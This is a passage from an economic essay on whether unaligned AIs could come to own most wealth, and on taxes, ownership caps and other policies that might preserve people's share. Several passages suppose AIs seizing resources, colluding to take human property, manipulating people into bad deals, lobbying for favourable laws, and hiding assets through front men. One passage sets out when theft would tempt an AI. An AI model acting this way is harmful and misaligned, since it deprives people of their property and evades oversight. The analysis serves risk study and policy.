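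On the other hand, an AI's goals might not extend beyond its current task. Companies train models largely by scoring them on tasks that end within hours or days. An AI that cared only about its score might seize resources to finish a task but would have no use for wealth afterwards. Beren Millidge thinks companies have little reason to build independent agents with long-term goals, since customers want AIs that follow instructions. One commenter replied that an employee who can pursue a long-term goal is worth more than one who can't, so companies will build such agents quickly. However, an agent can be good at running a ten-year project without wanting anything for itself in ten years. Nobody knows how often training AIs to carry out long projects would also give them long-term goals of their own.

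Some goals require spending now. An AI that wanted to win an election next year, or to help people who are ill today, would gain nothing by waiting a century. Its fortune would shrink as it pursued its goal, just as a person's fortune shrinks when they spend it on living well.

An AI might also expect a successor with different goals to replace it. If it has a 50% chance of losing its capital this way each year, it in effect discounts the future by about 69% a year, and at ordinary returns it should spend its capital rather than save it. Millidge describes a similar problem for an AI that wants to settle distant stars. Messages would take years to arrive, so it would have to send successors and trust them. If it expected their values to drift too far, it would have no reason to send them. An AI that could copy its goals reliably would not have this problem.

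Rivalry between AIs could make them save either more or less. Millidge points out that an AI that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staplers have less to trade than two people with many different wants, so they may end up fighting over resources. If they spent their capital on attacking each other, people's share of wealth would grow. But an AI that feared its rivals might save more to avoid falling behind. However, Millidge thinks AIs may cooperate much better than people do, because they could share their thoughts directly, remember past betrayals and merge.

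Even if most AIs were impatient, a few patient owners would be enough to catch up with people's wealth, as Patel argued. Suppose that unaligned AIs own 1% of all wealth, but only one hundredth of this belongs to AIs that reinvest everything, while the others soon spend what they have. If people spend 2% of their wealth a year, the patient AIs catch up with them after 460 years, which is only twice the 230 years it would take if all the AIs reinvested everything.

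### Could AIs gain share without saving more?

In his 2024 essay, Beren Millidge compares human owners in an AI economy to Europe's landowning aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, yet within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players because industrialists who started with much less earned far higher returns on factories and railways. His argument doesn't involve how much either side saves, so if it is right, people could lose share even if they saved as much as AIs did.

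The aristocrats' wealth was in land. They knew how to judge a farm but not a factory. A landowner could rent a site to an industrialist at the market price, but couldn't tell how much the factory would earn, so the industrialist kept most of the gain. In an AI economy, the most valuable assets might be computing power, AI systems or something nobody has thought of yet. Human investors might understand these no better than the aristocrats understood factories.

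Millidge doubts that people could keep their share of wealth by buying a small part of everything. Stock market funds mostly hold established companies, while much of the growth in a changing economy comes from new ones that outsiders can't easily invest in. The most successful start-ups often need little outside money, so their founders keep most of the shares, as AIs would if they founded these companies. AI managers would also know far more about a business than its human shareholders, who might lose control of it well before they lost ownership.

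Suppose that nobody spends anything and that AIs capture a fixed percentage of the growth in people's wealth. If they capture 1%, people still own 93% of all wealth once the economy has grown 1,000-fold. If they capture 10%, people own half, and if they capture 50%, people own only 3%. Millidge guesses that established owners receive less than half of the new value in today's economy. The rest now goes to other people, such as founders and workers, and he doesn't estimate how much would go to AIs. If all of it did, people's share would end up near the bottom of this range.

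Faster growth speeds up the loss because each round of new companies comes sooner. An economy growing 3% a year takes about 230 years to grow 1,000-fold, while one growing 30% a year takes about 26.

One reader of the essay on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the families that survived, and that revolutions and land reforms wiped out many more. Where nobles lost their land by force, their decline is weak evidence that new owners can simply outgrow old ones.

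A stronger objection is that people would have AIs working for them too. Another commenter under Beren Millidge's essay argued that if aligned AIs are as capable as unaligned ones, human owners will be like aristocrats with loyal industrialists and workers as good as anyone else's. People with 90% of the capital would then have about 90% of the founders and keep most of the growth. This is the strategy-stealing assumption again, applied to starting companies. Millidge's argument therefore works best if aligned AIs are less capable than unaligned ones, or if people don't let them act freely. Better forecasts would have a similar effect on returns, whichever side had them.

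### Would AIs respect human property?

Everything so far assumes that AIs leave people's property alone, and many writers on AI risk think they would not. Mowshowitz quotes several of them in *Dos Capital*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could destroy humanity, compares relying on property law to writing a claim of ownership on a card and waving it at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, notes that property rights have not survived past changes of this size.

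Some people argue that AIs will respect human property because AIs will need property rights among themselves. If there are many AIs with different goals, each will want to make contracts, invest for the long term and keep what it earns. If they took everything people owned, each would have reason to worry that its own group would be next, since today's best AI will be obsolete once a better one arrives. Similarly, young people rarely try to confiscate the savings of everyone over 80, partly because they expect to be old themselves. AIs might even support laws that pay people an income if the same laws protected older AIs. Theft would also be risky, and AIs that could get rich legally would have little need for it. Mowshowitz mentions Guive Assadi's related proposal to give AIs property rights so that they have a stake in the legal system.

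Mowshowitz replies that AIs could respect each other's property and still take people's. Governments have often protected the property of powerful groups while seizing that of powerless ones, particularly if they were rich. The argument from precedent holds only if AIs can't draw a line between people and all AIs, including obsolete ones, and that line might be easy to draw. AIs would need general rules most if they were numerous and couldn't trust one another. If they could read each other's thoughts or merge, as Millidge suggests, they could agree to rob people without much fear of one another.

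AIs might also take people's wealth legally. One LessWrong commenter noted that people can be talked into bad deals, so an AI that was good at persuasion could get more out of them than today's economy would suggest. AIs could also lobby for laws that favour them. This would reduce the human share of wealth, just as a lower return on human wealth would.

Whether theft would tempt an AI depends partly on how much it already owns. Suppose that an AI cares only about how much it owns, and that a failed attempt to seize everything would leave it with nothing. If it expects its share of wealth to stay the same, it should try whenever the chance of success is higher than that share. An AI with 1% of all wealth should try at any chance above 1%, while one with half would need a chance above 50%, and one with 99% would have almost nothing to gain. An AI is therefore most tempted when it is poor,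 which is probably also when it is least able to succeed.

A very patient AI may have less reason to steal than this suggests. If people steadily spend their wealth, it can expect to own almost everything eventually, and theft would only get it there sooner. But if people began to save as much as the AI did, waiting would no longer increase its share, and theft would become more attractive. It might also steal rather than wait if it expected people to confiscate its wealth.

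## How much share is lost before growth reaches physical limits?

Growth has to end eventually because usable energy and matter are finite. If people consume a fixed share of their capital income until then, the wealth share they lose depends on how much growth is still possible, not on how fast it comes. If the Sun's output is the limit, people who start with 99% of all wealth end up with 82% if they consume a tenth of their capital income, and with almost nothing if they consume half.

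### Why the amount of growth decides the loss

Suppose again that people and AIs earn the same return, AIs spend nothing and wages are negligible. If people consume a share c of their capital income, AI wealth grows at the rate r and human wealth at (1 − c) × r. Call G the number of times over that fully reinvested capital can multiply before energy and matter run short. While the AI's wealth multiplies by G, people's wealth multiplies by only G^(1 − c). Dividing one by the other gives:

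final odds = starting odds × G^(−c)

If capital can grow 10,000-fold and people consume half of their capital income, the AI's wealth grows 10,000-fold and theirs grows 100-fold. The odds fall from 99 to 0.99, whether this takes thirty years or three thousand, because each doubling of reinvested capital lowers the odds by the same proportion. If people consume 10% of their capital income, each doubling lowers the odds by about 7%.

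Energy gives a rough idea of how large G could be. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), the world's energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules in 2025, an average of about 1.9 × 10^13 watts. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts. An economy that captured all of it would use about 2 × 10^13 times as much energy as today's, which is 44 doublings.

An economy that stayed on Earth would have to stop growing much sooner, because nearly all the energy it used would end up as heat. If energy use rose 90-fold, the waste heat would equal about 1% of the sunlight reaching the Earth and would warm the planet by roughly a degree. Machines orbiting the Sun could radiate their heat into space instead.

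The table shows where the human share ends up if it starts at 99%.

| Consumed share of capital income (c) | Growth stops at 90-fold | Growth stops at 2 × 10^13-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| 5% | 98.8% | 95.5% |
| 10% | 98.4% | 82% |
| 15% | 98.1% | 50% |
| 20% | 97.6% | 18% |
| 50% | 91% | 0.002% |

People keep their majority only if they consume less than 15% of their capital income. Even the very rich Norwegians who saved around 80% of their income would consume too much to keep it.

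The last column overstates how much people keep. It is based on a fully reinvested fortune multiplying 2 × 10^13 times, but the physical limit applies to the whole economy. If people's part of the economy grows more slowly, the AI's part can grow further before the total reaches the limit. With this correction, people who consume 10% of their income end up with 77% instead of 82%, and people who consume 20% end up with 8% instead of 18%.

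### When speed matters

If people spend a fixed fraction (m) of their wealth each year, their loss of share builds up over time, so they lose less before the limit if growth is faster. Capital that grows at a continuous rate of 30% a year reaches the Sun's limit in 102 years. If people spend 1% of their wealth a year, the odds fall to 36% of their starting value by then. With the same spending but growth of 100% a year, capital reaches the limit in 31 years, and the odds fall only to 74% of their starting value.

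| Growth rate of capital | Years to the limit | Human share if people spend 1% of wealth a year | Human share if they spend 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 613 | 18% | 0.0001% |
| 10% | 306 | 82% | 1% |
| 30% | 102 | 97% | 82% |
| 69% (doubling every year) | 44 | 98.5% | 96% |
| 100% | 31 | 98.6% | 97.5% |

People who spend 3% of their wealth consume 60% of their income at a 5% return, but only 3% of it at a 100% return.

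Some forecasts fall in the fast rows. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. He explains his method in the first part of a series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Once machines do all the work, the economy can grow only as fast as its factories, power plants and robots can build more of themselves. Binder calculates that speed for the whole supply chain, using government tables of what each industry uses to make its products.

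The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* covers ways to speed up growth, such as building cheaper equipment that wears out sooner and choosing the cheapest production methods from any time since 1947. Binder's central estimate of the maximum growth rate in that part is 100% to 200% a year, which means doubling every four to eight months.

These are maximum rates, and Binder notes that most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that "weak links", slow tasks on which the rest of production depends, would hold back a growth explosion, even though machines have improved much faster than workers.

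If people spent a fixed fraction of their wealth, they would lose more share when growth was slow. At 5% growth a year, people who spend 1% of their wealth lose their majority long before growth reaches the Sun's limit. But if some of the weak links were jobs that only people could do, people would still earn wages, which would offset part of the loss.

### Does wealth grow in step with energy?

Wealth has grown faster than energy use so far. Since the first edition of the Energy Institute's review, now in its 75th, energy use has increased sixfold and the world economy fourteenfold, according to Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy*. Growth in energy demand slowed from 2% in 2024 to 1.3% in 2025, partly because efficiency improved faster, according to the International Energy Agency's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew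 in 2025*.

If output kept outpacing energy in the same proportion, the economy could grow by a factor of about 4 × 10^19 before it used all the Sun's light. People who consumed a tenth of their income would then end up with 52% of all wealth instead of 82%.

But efficiency can't improve forever. Vinding's *The future of growth* quotes a calculation by Robin Hanson, who assumed that the world economy kept doubling every fifteen years or so. After ten thousand years it would have grown by a factor of 10^200, but our galaxy contains only about 10^70 atoms. Each atom would have to support 10^130 times as much output as the whole world produces today.

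Growth could also continue past the limit set by sunlight. The Sun will turn less than a thousandth of its mass into light during its lifetime, so an economy able to convert matter into energy by other means could keep growing for longer. Growth might instead slow before that limit, if energy became so plentiful that more of it added little to anyone's wealth. A shortage of materials could also end growth early, although Binder argues in the Forethought podcast interview *How fast is post-AGI growth* that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier.

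These uncertainties matter much less if people consume little. Each tenfold increase in G reduces people's odds by 2% if they consume 1% of their income, by 21% if they consume 10%, and by 68% if they consume 50%. At 1%, even a millionfold error in the estimate of G hardly matters.

People could also keep more of their share by stopping growth early. If they consumed half their income, they would still own 76% of everything after a thousandfold rise in reinvested capital. But everyone would have to stop, including the AIs, and Binder thinks competition makes such restraint unstable.

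### What happens to shares after growth ends

Once the economy has reached its physical limits, an AI that wants to reinvest has nothing new to build, so it can increase its share only by buying what others own. People who sell none of their assets therefore keep their share, even if they consume all the income from them. If they had done the same while the economy was growing, their share would have fallen almost to zero.

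Suppose people own 82 of the last 100 solar collectors and AIs own 18, and that each collector earns 4% of its price a year after repairs. If people spend 4% of their wealth each year, they will still own 82 collectors a thousand years later. If they spend 5%, they have to sell 1% of their collectors every year, and after 69 years they own 41.

AIs would probably pay a lot for collectors. A collector that earns $4 a year forever is worth $100 to a person with a discount rate (ρ) of 4%, but $4,000 to an AI with a discount rate of 0.1%. At any price in between, both sides would consider the sale a good deal. Mitra and Sorger's result about the Ramsey conjecture applies to an economy like this, in which the most patient owner ends up with everything.

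The high price patient AIs will pay makes selling more tempting, but it would also slow their buying, because they have to pay for collectors out of their own income. If a collector costs 25 years of the income it produces, AIs that spend everything they earn on more collectors go from 18 collectors to 50 in about 26 years. If it costs 1,000 years of that income, they need about 1,000 years.

People who couldn't sell would be safe from this temptation. Borissov and Pakhnin compare two ways of owning a resource that runs out, such as oil, in an economy where people differ in patience. If individuals own the resource, the most patient end up with all of it and all the capital, while everybody else lives on wages. If the public owns it, the most patient still end up with all the capital, but everyone receives an equal part of the income from the resource. In the model, that income is a fixed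 share of total output, so people would keep that share however rich the owners of capital became.

Public owners use the resource up faster than private owners, because a majority vote decides how much to extract. In the model, each voter wants to extract a fraction of the resource each year equal to their yearly discount on the future. If the typical voter discounts by 2% a year, 13% of the resource is left after a century. If the most patient people own it privately and discount by 0.1% a year, 90% is left. The difference would matter for fuel or metals, but less for sunlight, because using today's sunlight does not reduce tomorrow's.

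### Would settling space bring back the loss?

An economy that filled the solar system could still expand to other stars. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives about 10^10 target stars in our galaxy and 10^22 in the part of the universe that anyone could ever reach. If every reachable star were worth as much as the Sun, G would rise to about 2 × 10^35. Under the formula, people would then hold 63% of all wealth if they consumed 5% of their income throughout, and 3% if they consumed 10%.

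The formula assumes that owners who invest more see their wealth grow faster, but in space the speed of light limits how fast anyone can expand. The volume that settlers can reach grows roughly with the cube of time. After 1,000 years, it grows by about 0.3% a year, and an owner can't speed this up much by saving more.

Launching the settlers would not take many resources either. Sandberg calculates that if a civilization could turn matter into energy perfectly, the resources of one solar system would be enough to send millions of kilograms of probes towards each of the 10^22 stars at 96% of the speed of light. People could use half of the solar system for their own comfort and still send half as much.

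In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman argued that people who want good lives don't have to fall behind in such a race. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations that start expanding at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people living rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can travel almost as fast as the Locusts if they put off producing happy lives until they reach the most distant galaxies they can.

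The Eudaimonians' probes have to carry an extra instruction about what to do at the end. Each probe already needs an enormous store of technical and astronomical data, so Shulman suggests the instruction might add a billionth to that data and slow the probe by a trillionth. After a journey of 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, or about four days.

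Because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies are moving out of reach, both groups run out of new territory before that tiny handicap can put the Eudaimonians far behind. With endless room, the Locusts would eventually surround them and take almost everything beyond. The Eudaimonians could also keep their goals intact as they spread, because computers can compare copies of their instructions and correct errors. In the terms used here, they consume almost nothing while growth lasts and begin to consume once it ends, when they can consume all their income without losing any share.

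Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, expected the race to settle stars to change who takes part in it. In his model, nobody can enforce property rights over stars that no one has reached, so the first to arrive gets each one. Settlers hop from star to star and differ in what they want. After enough hops, only settlers who do whatever it takes to stay at the front are left there. They put their resources into launching more probes, and on average only one of the probes launched from each star settles another.

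Settlers who fall behind but keep the same preferences hurry to catch up instead of building anything lasting. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that turns kindling to ash but leaves "slow-burning trunks mostly untouched". His comparison suggests that a good deal of the universe's wealth would remain for more patient settlers, because the first wave ignores resources that take a long time to exploit. He does not estimate how much the first wave would use up, but he notes that a second wave moving at 79% of its speed could reach half as much space.

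Hanson and Shulman disagree partly about how many separate trips settlers would make. Hanson's settlers make many short trips, which gives selection the many generations it needs. Sandberg points out that probes sent directly over long distances would have few generations, leaving little time for selection. He also finds that the energy used to accelerate probes would be very small compared with the resources within reach. Going from 96% to 99% of the speed of light nearly doubles the energy a probe carries but gets it there only 3% sooner. Dust and radiation also make very high speeds dangerous.

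Sandberg warns that bad rules at the start could lead to great waste later, because groups that have settled far apart can no longer coordinate. In Hanson's (2008) *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, the outcome likewise depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate at a crucial time.

Sandberg's analysis also suggests that people's share matters a great deal when the race begins. If two groups start from the same place and know each other's plans, the one with more resources can send a slightly faster probe to every star and claim them all. At that point, 51% of the solar system could be worth far more than 49%. According to the earlier table, people who had consumed more than 15% of their capital income would start the race with the smaller share.

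The weaker side still has a chance if it launches in secret, if it first collects energy from nearby stars, or if both sides reach the highest safe speed, where extra resources no longer help. In one of Sandberg's examples, the stronger group sends a probe directly to a star 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. The weaker group would take 361 years to go directly, but only 214 years if it gathered resources nearby first. The stronger group could have prevented this by claiming the nearby stars itself.

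In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished two problems that people often treat as one. If people compete with an AI that wants paperclips, both sides lose when they burn resources in a race, so both have a reason to agree to slow down. A Locust has no such reason, and might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, because it has no other use for the galaxy. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about agreements with the paperclip kind of AI, but thinks Locusts may well make the strategy-stealing assumption false. He adds that he is no expert on the physics of space settlement, which determines how much faster a Locust could travel by burning more resources.

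He also doubts that anyone can be confident defenders would have the advantage in a space war. Sandberg assumes that nobody would attack a settled star, because its owners could destroy its resources before the attacker got them. That threat would not deter an attacker who didn't care about keeping the resources.

A race can make both sides poorer without changing their shares of wealth. Suppose two sides compete for a prize and each wins a part in proportion to what it spends. If both are equally strong and want to keep what they don't spend, each spends a quarter of the prize's value. Together they waste half of its value, but they still split the prize equally.

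Suppose the rival is a Locust that spends everything it has, and the prize is worth 100 units. If the Locust has 1 unit and people have 99, people do best by spending 9, which wins them 90% of the prize. If each side has 50 units, people do best by spending about 21, which wins them only 29%. They could win half by matching the Locust, but only by spending everything they already owned.

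## Which policies could slow or stop the erosion?

A permanent tax on AI-held capital, with the revenue paid to people, could keep the human share of wealth from falling below a chosen level. Most other proposed taxes are meant to reduce inequality among people, and some would leave a thrifty AI untaxed. People could also slow the decline in their share without a tax, by limiting what AIs may own or by letting aligned AIs save on their behalf.

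### A tax on AI wealth

Suppose governments take a fraction τ of all AI wealth each year and give it to people, who add it to their own wealth and keep spending a fraction m of the total. As before, both sides earn the same return, AIs spend nothing and wages are negligible. The odds then grow each year at this rate:

(τ ÷ human share) − m

The human and AI shares of wealth stay constant if the tax rate, τ, equals the fraction of their wealth that people spend each year, m, times the human share. If people spend 2% of their wealth a year, a tax of 1.98% holds their share at 99%, and a tax of 1% holds it at 50%.

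| Human share to hold | Tax needed if people spend 1% | If they spend 2% | If they spend 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.99% | 1.98% | 3.96% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The required tax rate rises with people's spending, because the tax has to close a larger growth gap, and with their share of wealth. When people and AIs own 50 units each, a 1% tax moves half a unit a year from AIs to people. This slows the growth of AI wealth by one percentage point and speeds up the growth of human wealth by one point. Together, these changes offset the 2% of their wealth that people spend each year. When people own 99 units and AIs own one, the revenue is too small to make people noticeably richer, so the tax has to close the whole gap by slowing the growth of AI wealth.

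A tax too low to stop the erosion still slows it and preserves part of the human share. At any fixed tax rate τ below m, that share eventually settles at τ ÷ m, so if m is 2%, a 1% tax leaves people with half of all wealth. Under that tax, people still own about 92% after 230 years, when untaxed AIs would have caught up.

This works only if people treat the revenue as savings. If they spend all of it on top of their usual spending, the tax slows the growth of the AIs' wealth but adds nothing to people's wealth. To stop the erosion, the tax then has to equal m at every share. A 1% tax only delays parity from 230 years to 460.

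*Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) studies a more extreme case, in which an AI already owns all the capital and people live entirely on the tax. The government has to decide how much of the AI's growing capital to take each year. If people have a curvature (γ) of 1, the best yearly tax on the capital equals their discount rate, which Korinek and Lockwood put at about 4%. That rate doesn't depend on how productive the capital is or what the AI wants. With a γ of 2 and capital that could grow by 20% a year, the best rate is about 11%, because people who expect to be much richer later want more now.

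People in this model own nothing, but their income grows in step with the AI's capital, so a permanent tax is a kind of ownership. If the AI spends nothing, the present value of a tax at any constant rate equals all of the AI's wealth, for the same reason that spending a constant fraction forever uses up all of people's wealth. But the tax is worth that much only if the government can keep collecting it.

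The main drawback, as Trammell and Patel acknowledge, is slower growth, because an automated economy would grow through saving. If AIs owned nearly everything and people consumed the revenue from a 2% tax, the economy after 50 years would be about 37% as large as without the tax.

### Taxes that miss a thrifty AI

Korinek and Lockwood prefer to tax consumption while people are still the main consumers. A constant consumption tax doesn't discourage saving, because with a 25% tax, for example, a dollar buys 80 cents' worth of goods whether its owner spends it now or in thirty years. If the government pays the revenue out equally, poor people gain.

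However, the human share of wealth would keep falling under a consumption tax, because the tax moves money from some people to others and an AI that reinvests everything pays nothing. For the same reason, Trammell and Patel expect capital to become completely concentrated under such a tax, even among people. An AI that did spend might still avoid the tax, because a new data centre for its own projects isn't human consumption.

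Corporate income tax looks more promising, since it already applies to owners that aren't people. But companies can usually deduct interest and the falling value of their equipment, which roughly exempts the normal return on investment. Korinek and Lockwood note that the effective tax rate on debt-financed investments can even be negative. Governments would have to remove these deductions to slow an AI company that borrowed to build more machines.

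A flat tax on everybody's capital would have the same effect on the human share as a tax on AI capital alone, if people received all the revenue and still spent the same fraction of their wealth. For example, if people had 99 units of capital and AIs had 1, a 2% tax would collect 1.98 from people and 0.02 from the AIs, and people would receive all of it. Tax officials wouldn't need to know which owners were AIs, which could be a great advantage if AIs hid behind human owners.

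The progressive capital tax that Trammell and Patel recommend is less neutral because it raises the human spending rate, taking from rich people who save and giving to poorer people who spend more. If half of human wealth belongs to people who spend nothing and the other half to people who spend 3%, the average is 1.5%. Moving all of it to the spenders would raise the average to 3% and double the AI tax needed to maintain a given human share. AIs might also avoid the higher rates by dividing their capital among thousands of copies, each below the threshold. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to treat copies with the same goals as a single owner.

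Inheritance taxes probably discourage saving less than other capital taxes. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that about half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. They suggest taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones, perhaps with a payment to every newborn. But an AI that doesn't die would not pay the tax, so the tax reduces the human share of wealth if the government spends the revenue. Lawmakers could instead charge owners that don't die 40% of their wealth every 35 years. That equals about 1.5% a year, enough to hold the human share at around 73% if people saved the revenue and spent 2% of their wealth a year.

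Owners can't respond to a land tax by moving the land abroad or producing less of it. But natural resources earn only about 5% of all income. If AIs owned resources in proportion to their wealth and capital returned 5%, taxing away all their resource income would equal a 0.25% wealth tax, which would hold the human share at about 12%. Trammell and Patel expect resources to earn nearly all income once solar panels and robot factories fill the world. A resource tax could therefore protect the human share much better at that point than while the economy is still growing.

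### Spending rules and universal basic capital

Governments could also require large owners to spend some of their wealth each year. American foundations already face such a rule, and Trammell and Patel suggest extending it to rich individuals. If AIs had to spend 2% of their wealth a year, the same rate as people, neither side's share would grow. The rule would amount to a 100% tax on saving above some limit, and owners would try to label investments, such as research, as spending. An AI could also comply by turning 2% of its capital into paperclips every year, which would protect people's share but waste the resources.

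Trammell and Patel also mention the opposite rule, a maximum spending rate for people, so that nobody permanently runs down the capital their heirs will need. Cutting human spending from 2% to 1% would double the time to parity. A cap needs no cooperation from AIs, but it would restrict how people use their own money and would be hardest on those with little.

Trammell and Ho warn in *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026) that people who lose their jobs to AI and have little saved could be unable to support themselves. Under universal basic capital, everyone would receive a stake in companies and live partly on the dividends. Growiec and colleagues describe a version in which large firms hand over part of their shares to a public fund, which issues equal "supershares" to all citizens.

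Growiec and colleagues say people must not be able to sell these stakes or accumulate more of them, or the stakes would stop reducing inequality. People who needed cash would sell to more patient owners if sales were allowed, and the thrifty would end up with most of the stakes if accumulation were. The ban on sales also helps preserve the human share, because it keeps people from selling to AIs. The ban on accumulation could slightly reduce that share, since people who wanted to reinvest their dividends would have to buy ordinary shares instead.

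Handing out stakes once would not stop people's share from shrinking. Suppose people own 30 units of capital through such a scheme and AIs own 70, capital returns 5%, and people spend all their dividends. The AIs reinvest their returns and build 3.5 new units in the first year. To keep people's share at 30%, the government has to give people 1.05 of those units, which is a 1.5% tax on AI wealth, the same rate the formula gives. Universal basic capital protects the human share permanently only if people's stakes grow with all capital, including what AIs build later.

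Larsen and co-authors propose making companies buy permits before they build robots or computers, and paying the revenue to citizens. Evasion would be harder because payment comes before construction. If a permit costs a quarter as much as the machine, an AI with a 5% return can expand by only 4% a year, and one with a 50% return by only 40%. The permit therefore takes one percentage point off growth in the first case and ten in the second. This suits a population that spends a fixed fraction of its income, because its spending also rises with returns. A tax on the use of AI software would do less in the long run, since Growiec and colleagues expect nearly all income to go to the owners of hardware.

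### Why capital could escape

Investors can avoid a tax by building their next factory in another country, without moving the existing one. In the earlier example of an investor in two countries, a 100% return would give the low-tax country twice the other's capital within a year. The high-tax country's capital shrinks faster when machines wear out quickly. If equipment loses 30% of its value a year, a country that gets no new investment loses half of its taxable capital in about two years.

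Governments can pressure small tax havens today. In 2010 the United States got Switzerland to give up its bank secrecy by threatening a 30% tax on payments to banks that didn't report American customers. But a haven in an automated economy might not stay small. If the world's capital doubled in a year and all the new capital went to a country that began with 1%, that country would end the year with just over half. It might then be rich enough to threaten anyone who tried to punish it. Some owners might build in international waters or in space, where no country has jurisdiction. Trammell and Patel have some hope that AI will make agreements easier to monitor and enforce.

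A government can respond by taxing what a foreign owner earns from local customers. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country much like Britain, with 2,000 simulated households and an AI company based abroad. The company charges licence fees worth about 13% of the country's output and uses the money to buy local capital. Growiec and colleagues point out that it makes no difference to a country's residents whether a foreigner or an autonomous AI takes the income, so the foreign company can stand in for an AI owner.

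| Tax in the simulation | Foreign owner's final share of the country's capital |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| 15% on income from robots | 64% |
| 10% on AI revenue earned in the country | 51% |
| 30% on licence fees sent abroad, paid out to residents | 40% |

A wealth tax based on residence can't reach the owner, because the owner and its intellectual property are abroad. Ordinary corporate tax also misses most of the money, since the local business deducts the licence fee as a cost. Booking revenue in another country helps the owner avoid the two more effective taxes, but moving servers abroad doesn't. When Wossnig lets the owner shift revenue easily, the owner's share under a combination of taxes rises from about 34% to 48%. If the owner also offers less AI when taxes cut its profit, the country's output falls to about four-fifths of what it would be without the taxes.

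The percentages depend heavily on assumptions. Wossnig chose the size of the fee rather than estimating it, and the owner can reach 69% only if it reinvests all its fees in the country. If it takes the fees out of the country as goods, it ends up with none of the capital. The owner also gains largely from market power, so the simulation is weak evidence about an AI that gets ahead by thrift alone. Competition from free AI models could eliminate the fees without a tax, but the government would then have no fees to tax. Taxes on local sales also require local customers, so AIs that traded mostly with one another could avoid these taxes.

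### Limits on ownership and saving by proxy

Lawmakers could cap the share of all wealth that AIs own. A 1% cap would work like a tax whose rate rises and falls with people's spending. If people spent 2% of their wealth each year, AIs at the cap would have to give up 1.98% of theirs.

A complete ban on AIs owning assets would be simpler to write, but *Dos Capital* warns that it would make it hard for AIs to do business. A cap would be a compromise, letting AIs hold working funds but not build up fortunes. Officials would still have to find AIs that hid wealth through human front men or secret wallets. A strict cap would also give up some of the safety that Salib and Goldstein hope to gain by giving AIs a stake in the law.

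Aligned AI could save for people instead. Korinek and Lockwood consider a nonprofit that runs such an AI for humanity's benefit. Each year it would spend a share of its resources equal to people's discount rate on them and reinvest the rest. With the 4% discount rate Korinek and Lockwood use, an unaligned AI that spent nothing would catch up in about 115 years. An AI that follows impatient people's wishes would invest better than they would, but it would lose share just as fast.

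The AI would have to be more patient than its clients, at least with part of their money. Clients could agree to this in advance by telling the AI to reinvest a tenth of their wealth and never release it, with the same effect as an earmarked endowment. They would give up the chance to change their minds, and they would have to trust the AI a great deal, because handing wealth to an unaligned manager hurts the odds more than consuming it.

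### Who has to agree

| Remedy | Whose agreement it needs | Once people own less than half |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on AI capital, or permits | Almost every country where AIs could build | The rate that holds the share is lower, but AIs have more means to resist |
| Flat consumption tax | One country's voters | Still misses AIs that save |
| Progressive capital tax | Most countries with capital | Helps only if large AI owners pay |
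| Inheritance tax | One country's voters, or most countries if it covers AIs | Misses AIs unless they pay at fixed intervals |
| Spending minimum for AIs | Almost every country where AIs could build | Works if AIs obey |
| Spending limit for people | Each country's voters | Slows further loss |
| Universal basic capital | Voters, and the countries where the firms operate | Existing stakes survive if courts protect them, but topping them up means taxing the majority owners |
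| Cap on AI ownership | Almost every country | Means confiscating much of the world's capital |
| Saving by aligned AI | Each saver | Preserves the share that is left |

Humans could still have all the votes even if they owned only a minority of wealth. Trammell and Patel think redistribution would be easier in an automated democracy, because governments would no longer need to reward work, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. They also argue that people can keep political power without being needed for production, as long as enough of them could do serious damage if ignored.

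A commenter on their essay doubted this. Biological weapons, for example, threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. If the threat did work, governments would have a reason to keep the human population small and closely watched.

Democracy would also stop protecting people's wealth if AIs gained the vote and outnumbered human voters. AIs could then tax human wealth and keep the revenue, which would shrink the human share just as extra spending does. A high enough land tax could force people with little income to sell their homes.
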